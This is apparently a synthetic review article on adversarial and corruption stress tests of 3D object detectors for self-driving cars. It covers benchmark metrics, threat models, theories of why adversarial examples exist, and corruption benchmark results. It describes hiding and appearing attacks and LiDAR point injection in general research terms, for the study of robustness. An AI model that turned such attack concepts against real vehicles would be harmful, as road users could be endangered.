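# Adversarial stress tests of perception in autonomous driving, and what standard benchmarks miss

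## How driving perception is built, scored and attacked

Perception is the software in a self-driving car that turns sensor data into a list of the objects, lanes and signs around the car. Researchers usually run it on thousands of labelled frames from recorded drives, compare its output with the labels and report its average accuracy as a single score. In an adversarial stress test, the tester instead sets a limit on how far an input may change and searches within that limit for the input on which the software does worst.

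A perception model can score best on a standard benchmark and still do badly under attack. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared five detectors that use only cameras. BEVFormer had the highest score on the usual detection measure, 37.0 out of 100. When a search algorithm changed each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, BEVFormer's score fell to 6.3, one of the lowest of the five.

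### From sensor data to steering

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, describes the sensors on a typical research car. Six cameras cover all directions, each taking 12 pictures a second. A LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, spins 20 times a second and returns a cloud of 3D points, accurate to about 2 cm, out to about 70 m. Five radars add coarse positions and good speed measurements. Each camera fires as the laser sweeps across the middle of its view, so the picture and points show almost the same instant. Camera images are rich in detail but don't measure distance directly, which LiDAR does precisely. LiDAR points are sparse, however, and a distant bicycle may get only a few of them. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports about 34,000 points in an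 average nuScenes frame.

The next step is *detection*. Many current detectors are bird's-eye-view (BEV) models, which merge sensor data into one overhead map of the scene. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the robotaxi company Waymo. One network sorts the LiDAR points into small cells and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each cell. Another extracts features from the camera images, and a further step uses estimated depth to place them on the overhead map. Radar features and a prior map of the surroundings go into the same grid. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, processes the result, and its output layers give 3D boxes around objects, along with occupied space, lanes and road edges. Each box has seven numbers (three for the centre, three for the size, one for the heading), an object class and a confidence between 0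 and 1.

*Tracking* then links boxes from frame to frame. The baseline tracker that Sun and colleagues built for Waymo's data discards detections with a score below 0.2 and matches the rest to existing tracks by how much the boxes overlap. It updates each track with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement. A track's score rises when a detection matches it and falls by 0.3 when none does, with a ceiling of 3. A track at the ceiling therefore takes ten frames in a row without a match, or one second at ten frames per second, to reach zero. As a result, a detector error in a single frame may not affect the driving. The tracker can also keep a false object after the detector has stopped reporting it.

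*Prediction* software uses the tracks to estimate where other road users are heading. *Planning* software computes a path and a speed, and *control* software turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) stress in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving software, that a perception error may not change how the car drives. The detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter for braking, or the tracker may keep following an object through the frames in which the detector misses it. Component-level tests, which score the perception model alone, are therefore distinguished from system-level tests, which score the behaviour of the whole driving system. Some system-level tests run in a *closed loop*, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes late, for example, the obstacle is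 closer in the next frame.

End-to-end models merge some or all of these steps into one network. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, give examples ranging from PilotNet, which maps camera images directly to driving actions, to DriveVLM, which brings a vision-language model into planning. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that end-to-end designs served only for demonstration, but Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, whose review covers work up to May 2025, describe an industry trend towards them. A network that maps pixels to a path may not output object boxes, in which case the tester has to score the path or the driving itself. There may also be no separate tracker to compensate for an error.

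The consequences of an error also depend on who is driving. With a Level 2 system on the industry's automation scale, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 robotaxi needs no human driver, but it operates only in certain places and conditions.

### How a benchmark scores a model

Much of the research relies on three public benchmarks.

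| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2012 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Size | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds |
| Labels | about 80,000 objects | 1.4 million 3D boxes | about 12 million 3D boxes |
| Rule for a correct box | overlap | distance between centres | overlap |
| Main score | average precision | NDS | average precision weighted by heading |

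Scoring starts by matching predicted boxes to labelled ones. KITTI and Waymo use *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover (in a flat image, area replaces volume). A car needs an IoU of 0.7 and a pedestrian 0.5, according to both KITTI's official page (cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, 2012) and Waymo's *3d detection* challenge page.

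The overlap rule is strict. If a predicted box has the right size and heading but sits a distance d too far forward, its IoU is (L − d)/(L + d), where L is the object's length. For a car 4.73 m long, the default size in Sun and colleagues' detector, the box fails once d exceeds about 0.83 m. For a pedestrian 0.9 m deep, the limit is 0.3 m. Camera-only models often misjudge distance by more than that, and when Caesar and colleagues applied the overlap rule to them, the models' scores for pedestrians and bicycles dropped to zero. nuScenes therefore counts a box as correct if its centre lies close enough to the labelled centre on the ground. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that this separates finding an object from measuring its exact extent, for which LiDAR often returns too few points.

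The next step turns matches into *average precision* (AP), one object class at a time. *Precision* is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it found. Suppose the test data contain four cars and a model outputs five car boxes. Sorted by confidence, they might look like this:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
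| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each recall level is the best the model reaches at that recall or higher. The two most confident boxes contribute 0.25 × 1.00 each, and the box at 0.60 contributes 0.25 × 0.75. The fourth car, which the model never found, contributes nothing. The AP is therefore 0.69. If the same model has an AP of 0.83 for pedestrians, its *mean average precision* (mAP) over the two classes is 0.76. nuScenes repeats the calculation for centre-distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the results over these thresholds and ten classes.

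Small choices in scoring can change the results. Until October 2019, KITTI sampled the precision-recall curve at eleven recall levels, including zero, so a single correct, confident box earned 1/11 of the score, or about 9 points out of 100. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli, 2019) pointed out this flaw, and KITTI moved to 40 levels. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection* (Ma, 2023) applied KITTI's metric to nuScenes data and nuScenes's metric to KITTI data, and concluded that the metric is the main reason different methods lead on the two benchmarks.

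The *nuScenes Detection Score* (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five average errors, for position (in metres), size, heading (in radians), speed (in metres per second) and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors) / 10, where any error above 1 counts as 1.

In Caesar and colleagues' results, the LiDAR detector PointPillars has an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, which give an NDS of (1.525 + 3.00)/10, or 0.453. The camera-only MonoDIS has nearly the same mAP, 0.304, but an NDS of only 0.384, largely because it scores zero for speed, with an error of 1.55 m/s.

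Averages like this hide a lot even when no one is attacking the model. PointPillars has an mAP of 30.5%, but its AP is 68.4% for cars and only 1.1% for bicycles. In the worked example, missing the fourth car lowers AP by the same amount whether the car was 60 m away or directly ahead. AP also pools all frames, so missing one car for ten consecutive frames lowers it about as much as missing ten cars for one frame each. A tracker can probably bridge the one-frame gaps but not the long one. Caesar and colleagues were aware of this and added a tracking measure for the longest gap. Waymo excludes labelled objects with no LiDAR points, so missing them doesn't lower a model's score.

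Benchmark scores keep rising. The leading entry on the cvlibs page, a 2025 model, scores 98.06% for moderately difficult cars in camera images. Among models that use neither ensembles nor future frames, Li and colleagues raised the best Waymo test score from 80.2 to 81.8 in May 2026.

### The worst case within a budget

An *adversarial attack* is an input change that a tester or attacker finds by search, within a stated limit, to make a model fail. Let f be the model and x an input, let D(x, x′) measure how much two inputs differ, and let the *attack budget* ε (epsilon) be the largest difference allowed. An adversarial example is an input x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε on which f gives a wrong output. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes an *untargeted* attack, for which any wrong label will do, from a *targeted* attack, which must produce a particular label. For images, D is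 often the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack on BEVFormer used ε = 1 by this measure.

Now let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. A benchmark estimates something close to the average loss, and a stress test aims at the worst-case loss, here in the form that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*:

average loss = the mean, over all (x, y), of L(f(x), y)

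worst-case loss = the mean, over all (x, y), of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ within the budget around x

The worst-case loss takes the highest loss among each frame's permitted variants and averages it across the dataset. Natural-corruption benchmarks instead apply fog, blur or noise without searching for the worst case.

This quantity is hard to compute because it is a maximum. A few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but a maximum has to be searched for. The six images in one full-resolution nuScenes frame hold about 26 million colour values. Even at ε = 1, each value can go up, go down or stay the same, which makes 3 to the power of 26 million variants. Nobody can try them all, so testers use search algorithms, which give a *lower bound* on the maximum. If a search reaches a loss of 5, the true maximum is at least 5. A failed search proves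 much less, because a better one may succeed. According to Carlini and colleagues, this has happened repeatedly. Researchers propose a defence, and others soon show that the original evaluation was wrong or incomplete.

Worst-case scores show whether a harmful variant exists but not how many there are, as *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) points out. A model that fails on one variant of each frame and a model that fails on half of all variants both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

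### Attackers and success rates

Before testing, the tester has to write a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. In a *white-box* attack, the tester knows the model's internals. In a *black-box* attack, the tester can only observe the model's outputs, or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues did the latter by designing altered objects with full access to two detectors and then trying them on others. Carlini and colleagues prefer white-box evaluation because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

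Attack budgets differ by sensor. For cameras, the budget may be ε or the size of a printed patch. For LiDAR, *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulates laser attacks that add 100 to 1,000 points to a frame, or delete most or all points within a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. These limits are based on what published hardware can do.

Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about real attacks from tests that allow only small pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that these tests match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Shen and colleagues are more sceptical of such tests for driving, because an attacker has to turn the pixel change into something physical, such as a sticker or a laser beam. They excluded from their survey any paper that did not show how to do this. Both positions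 seem defensible, because the first concerns whether the model has a weakness and the second concerns whether an outsider could exploit it.

Zhao and colleagues describe two goals for attacks on object detectors. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss a real object, while an *appearing attack* makes it detect an object that is not there. Missing a vehicle can lead to a collision, and detecting a phantom obstacle can leave the car stuck in traffic or trigger emergency braking.

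Studies usually report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that cause the intended error. This rate depends on how a study defines that error. In ATLAS, injecting a car succeeds if any predicted box overlaps the injected car with an IoU of at least 0.7, and removing a car succeeds if no box overlaps the real car that well. By the arithmetic above, a box of the right size that sits 0.9 m too far forward misses this threshold. A real car detected with that offset would count as hidden, though a planner would probably still brake for it. A phantom car detected with the same offset would count as a failed attack, though the planner might well brake for that too. Strict overlap rules can therefore overstate the success of hiding attacks and understate that of appearing attacks, and ASRs from two studies are comparable only if their definitions match.

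### Security threat or measuring instrument

People run such attacks for two different purposes. One is *security testing*, where it matters what a real adversary could know, build and afford, and whether anyone would bother. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone would attack road signs, since there may be little money in making self-driving cars misread them.

A *stress test* does not require an adversary. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses the example of a self-driving car, where one may want to know how the car handles the worst case even if no attacker would ever try to cause a crash. The reason, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and most likely cannot tell the system from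 one that never fails. A directed search may find the failure quickly. If even a strong search finds nothing, Carlini and colleagues regard that as good evidence that chance will not produce a failure either.

A successful attack proves that a failing input exists within the attack budget, but it is very weak evidence of how often ordinary roads will produce one. Full access to the model is an advantage in a stress test, where the question is whether the budget covers conditions the car should handle. In a security test, that access may be the weakest assumption, because few attackers would have it.

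## Theory: why a high average score does not limit the worst case

An average over recorded frames puts no limit on what a model does with slightly different inputs. A model could fail only on images so rare that no test drive ever records one. It would have a perfect benchmark score, yet every frame in the test set could have a failing image that differs from it by at most one brightness level per pixel. Real networks come close to this, with failing inputs near almost every ordinary one. Researchers have proposed several explanations without settling on one, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call the geometric reasons "mysterious". Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, so its relevance to driving has to be argued separately.

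### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If each value can change by at most ε, the most harmful change moves every value by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this shifts the score by εmn.

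Take 100,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, which is one brightness level and the same budget as in the attack on BEVFormer:

aligned signs: shift = (1/255) × 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ 3.9

random signs: standard deviation of the shift = (1/255) × 0.01 × √100,000 ≈ 0.012

Suppose the score is the log-odds that a box contains a car, and that it starts at 2, which is a confidence of 0.88. The aligned change cuts the confidence to 0.13, low enough for Waymo's baseline tracker to discard the box. A random change of the same size typically moves the confidence by about 0.001. A random change would have to be 316 standard deviations from the mean to match the aligned one, so a tester who only adds random noise will never see this failure.

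The ratio between the two shifts is √n, so it grows with input size. It is about 5,100 for a nuScenes frame, which has 26 million colour values. Models with more inputs usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of the growth in the aligned shift. But if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the aligned shift still grows in proportion to √n. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence of a similar effect in classifiers.

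Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual building blocks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as each input value changes, and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L at x)

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this single step with an ε of 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Training on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel reduced the error rate under attack only to 86.2%. Training on the attacked digits, known as *adversarial training*, reduced it to 17.9%. The linear argument predicts this difference, because random noise has almost no component in the harmful direction.

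It also offers a reason why an attack built on one model often works on another. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same change causes errors in all of them. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly nonlinear model.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear argument. A network made of standard components is a patchwork of linear pieces. If the argument held exactly, an image and its attacked version would lie on the same piece, but the path between them crossed many pieces. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. The result rules out exact linearity, but a weaker version of the argument survives, because a function can change slope a little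 at every crossing and still climb steadily. Proofs about networks with random weights also support the weaker version. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews results for random, fully connected networks with n inputs, where an attack can succeed by changing the input by roughly 1/√n of its length. These networks are untrained, so the vulnerability does not require bad data or bad training.

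Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, apply similar arithmetic inside the network. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and each one slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make many small interferences add up. In toy models that stored 100 features in 20 units, models with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and only with an indirect measure.

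### What errors in random noise reveal

Random noise almost never finds the nearest failure, but the rate at which it causes errors indicates how near that failure is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The model errs when it exceeds d, the distance from the image to the boundary, so

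μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33σ away. The noise vector as a whole is much longer, about σ√n. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 3,072 colour values each, noise with σ = 0.1 puts a typical noisy copy at a distance of 5.54, while the nearest error is at 0.23. At the size of a nuScenes frame, the typical noisy copy would be at about 509 and the nearest error still at 0.23.

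The formula also shows how little the worst case gains from a better average:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1% to one in a billion, moves the boundary only 2.6 times as far away. Of the arguments here, this one probably explains most directly why a high average score can go with a poor worst case.

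Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were at about 31.

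A curved boundary doesn't protect the model in general either. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* shows that if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors (with μ below one half), then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. The theorem covers only the noisy copies. For the clean image, the only support is the measured agreement, which has exceptions, such as an adversarially trained MNIST classifier that resisted small changes but performed no better in noise.

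Tests with Gaussian noise also do not show how a model will perform in bad weather. Adversarial training improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained model scored 55.3% and the ordinary one scored 85.7%.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation. They generated images that a classifier confidently assigned to one class and measured in how many independent directions these images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were more robust. This is a correlation, and robust training may well cause the reduction in dimensions.

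### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. A *feature* here is any number f(x) computed from the image x, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is *useful* if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to each image. A fragile feature, which they call "non-robust", is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network will learn fragile patterns that people can't see as well as visible features such as ears and tails.

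In their main experiment, they slightly changed each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabeled it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog might be changed so that the classifier called it a cat, then labeled "cat". To a person, the new labels look wrong. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label, but the classifier still scored 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

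Later work narrows the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on fragile features without labels, for example by having them reconstruct damaged images. On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training on fragile features alone kept 64.5% of its normal accuracy, while two label-free methods kept only 7.4% and 14.1% of theirs. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This offers little reassurance for driving, because detectors there typically learn from labelled boxes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

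Some attacks don't use fragile features at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs". *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) found that a single pattern that works on many images carries much less signal from fragile features than a change made for one image. A printed patch on a road has to work in many frames, so fragile features may explain it less well than they explain a pixel change made for a single frame.

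### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If a model gets part of its accuracy from fragile features, removing them should lower its benchmark score. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which this loss is unavoidable. One strong feature matches the label y, which is +1 or −1, 95% of the time, and its values are too far apart for the attacker to flip. Each of d weak features is nearly pure noise, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d. The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker who can move each weak feature by 2η, which is small when d is large, can turn a mean of +η into −η, so that the average has the wrong sign in more than 99% of cases.

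Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. Consider a classifier that is 99% accurate. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, but the classifier can be wrong in at most 1%. When the strong and weak features disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attack makes the weak features point to the wrong answer, so in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the classifier is correct at most 20% of the time, or 19% overall. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More data won't help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is part of the task itself.

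Real classifiers show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones failed under smaller changes to the input. Its fitted curve shows the change needed to cause a failure shrinking by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that the trade-off is inherent. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. When classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust. Yet an ordinary network scored 93.8% on clean images and 0% under attack, and a network trained with one of the best robust methods scored 84.5% and 48.6%. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods.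 Adding a standard technique against overfitting raised the score under attack to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy.

Their argument shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier always exists but data may not be enough to find it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, for sufficiently flexible classifiers, robust training moves the decision boundary by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. With finite data, however, their guarantee can require up to 1/ε³ᵈ examples, where d is now the number of input values. For ten input values and an ε of 0.1, that is 10³⁰ examples.

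Theorems from 2026 support the opposite conclusion in particular settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a fixed loss of accuracy persists even with unlimited data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that adding hard training examples raises ordinary accuracy on hard cases but lowers robust accuracy on them. This would matter for driving if the same held for detectors, since collecting hard cases is a natural way to improve a detector. The trade-off appears to be real for current methods, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle. Whether it is inevitable depends on the task, and nobody has settled that question for road scenes.

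### What carries over to driving

The experiments behind all these explanations used image classifiers or toy models. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) showed that small changes to a single image could make Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, miss a stop sign, but it did not test why. A pattern had to be much more conspicuous to keep fooling the detector as the viewpoint changed.

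The linear argument should extend to detectors, because a box's confidence is also a score computed from many inputs. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a hiding attack has to suppress every one that covers the object, whereas an appearing attack needs to raise only one score. In the example with 100,000 inputs, even if 100 boxes had unrelated weights, a single change could lower all 100 scores by about 0.3 each, or 25 times the effect of random signs. Overlapping boxes use the same pixels and probably have related weights, which makes the hiding attack easier.

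The same calculation applies to larger changes to fewer inputs. A patch that covers 1% of the inputs and changes each by half the full range shifts the score by 5, compared with 3.9 from changing every input by one level. However, the linear approximation is much less reliable for such large changes. The argument is weaker still for LiDAR. It applies if an attacker slightly shifts each of the roughly 100,000 point coordinates in an average nuScenes frame, but laser attacks add and delete points, which none of the derivations above covers.

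The argument of Yang and colleagues also depends on the budget. When ε is one brightness level, a robust detector can exist in principle if any two scenes that need different boxes differ by more than two levels in at least one colour value. Adding a pedestrian to a daylight scene easily changes the image by that much, but on an unlit street it may not. A patch that covers the pedestrian removes all evidence of them, so no camera-only detector could be robust on that frame.

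Theory predicts that very small pixel changes can make detectors with high benchmark scores fail, that higher resolution alone won't prevent this, and that attacks will partly transfer between models trained on similar data. It also predicts that robust training will probably reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat, which tests on detectors can measure. It doesn't predict how far a particular detector's score will fall or how often ordinary roads will produce an input that makes it fail. It also doesn't show whether a harmful change still works when printed and seen from a moving viewpoint, or whether the error lasts long enough to affect the car's path.

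## Recorded-data tests with natural image changes

Fog, glare and motion blur usually change an image far more than an attack that moves each pixel by one brightness level, but nobody chooses them to defeat a particular model. Tests with such changes lie between a clean benchmark and a worst-case attack. Some studies, such as that of Zhu and colleagues, run both natural and adversarial tests on the same detectors. Most natural tests apply each change at a few fixed strengths, while fewer search for the setting at which the model does worst.

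### How corruption benchmarks are made

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) adapted the method from image classification. The tester uses software to add noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts to labelled images, then runs the model again and scores it against the original labels. Nothing else changes, so a lower score can only come from the corruption. The paper also recommends against training on its 15 corruptions, because the test should measure how a model handles corruptions it has never seen.

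Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, built such tests for LiDAR as well as cameras, with 27 corruptions in five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | 10 | missing LiDAR points, noise in point positions, camera noise |
| Motion | 3 | errors in correcting LiDAR points for the car's own movement, motion blur |
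| Object | 8 | points missing from an object, stretched or rotated objects |
| Alignment | 2 | camera and LiDAR out of position or out of step |

Each corruption has five severities. Noise in LiDAR point positions, for example, rises from 2 cm to 10 cm. Applied to the validation data of the three main benchmarks, the corruptions give KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of them, partly because KITTI lacks the position and timing data that some require. The robustness score is a plain average:

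corrupted score = the mean of the model's mAP over all corruption types and all five severities

relative corruption error = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

BEVFormer scores 41.7 on clean nuScenes frames and 22.8 on corrupted ones, so its relative corruption error is 45%. (All detection scores in this section are out of 100.)

*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 camera-based BEV models at three severities of eight corruptions: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and lost frames. Its dataset is also called nuScenes-C, but the contents differ from Dong and colleagues' version. The paper's *resilience rate* is a model's NDS under corruption divided by its NDS on clean data, averaged over the corruptions.

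### What the models lose

Camera-only models suffer most in Dong and colleagues' results for nuScenes-C:

| Model | Sensors | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Relative loss | mAP in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | cameras and LiDAR | 68.5 | 61.0 | 11% | 62.8 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3 | 49.8 | 16% | 55.9 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.7 | 22.8 | 45% | 5.7 |
| FCOS3D | cameras | 23.9 | 10.3 | 57% | 2.0 |

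The averages cover different corruptions for different sensors, so they allow only a rough comparison between sensor types. Within each type, models with higher clean scores generally have higher corrupted scores too, so a clean benchmark gives some information about robustness. But it can hide large differences between similar models. FUTR3D and TransFusion, which both combine cameras and LiDAR, have clean scores of 64.2 and 66.4. With errors in the correction for the car's movement, FUTR3D scores 31.9 and TransFusion 9.0. Camera noise affects FUTR3D more: it lowers FUTR3D's score by 12.9% and TransFusion's by 2.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute this contrast to how heavily each model relies on each sensor.

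They also conclude that motion corruptions are the most damaging group, but this depends on the severities they chose. The errors they add to the car's estimated rotation displace a point 50 m away by roughly 1 to 5 m, and even the loosest nuScenes rule rejects a box whose centre is more than 4 m off. Nobody has matched the severities of different corruptions to how often each occurs on the road.

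Recordings made in real rain and at night provide a partial check on simulated tests. BEVFormer scores 25.0 in simulated rain but 44.0 on nuScenes frames recorded in real rain, slightly above its score in sunshine. The simulated rain is evidently much harsher for cameras than the rain in the dataset. BEVFormer's score falls by about half in real night scenes, from 41.9 to 21.2. CenterPoint, which uses no cameras, also drops from 56.7 to 31.0 at night, so those scenes must differ in more than lighting. Simulated corruption avoids this problem by keeping the scene the same.

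In RoboBEV, Sparse4D's 12-point lead over DETR3D on clean data disappears under corruption. Sparse4D has a clean NDS of 54.4 and a resilience rate of 55%, while DETR3D has 42.2 and 71%. Multiplying the two figures gives both models an average NDS of 29.9 under corruption. A high resilience rate can also be misleading, since the highest in the benchmark, 77%, belongs to a small BEVFormer that doesn't use earlier frames and has a clean NDS of only 26.2.

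*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) extends the benchmark to include complete sensor failures. Blanking all the cameras reduces BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 62.5. Removing all LiDAR points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car reduces it to 7.9. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scores 35.6, so the combined model apparently never learned to use its cameras on their own.

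Xie and colleagues chose severities that would not destroy performance. This makes models easier to compare, but such a test is unlikely to find the point at which a model collapses.

Researchers still use and extend these benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares newer detectors on all 27 corruptions, and *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) introduces a new set of corruptions that affect all six cameras at once. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds corruptions of both LiDAR and cameras. It states that existing methods corrupt only one or the other, but Dong and colleagues' simulated weather already changed both. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one corrupted version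 of each frame, at severity 4 of 5. Two standard LiDAR detectors score 61.0 and 62.2 on KITTI cars in these frames. These scores are averages, not worst cases, because each frame has only one corrupted version.

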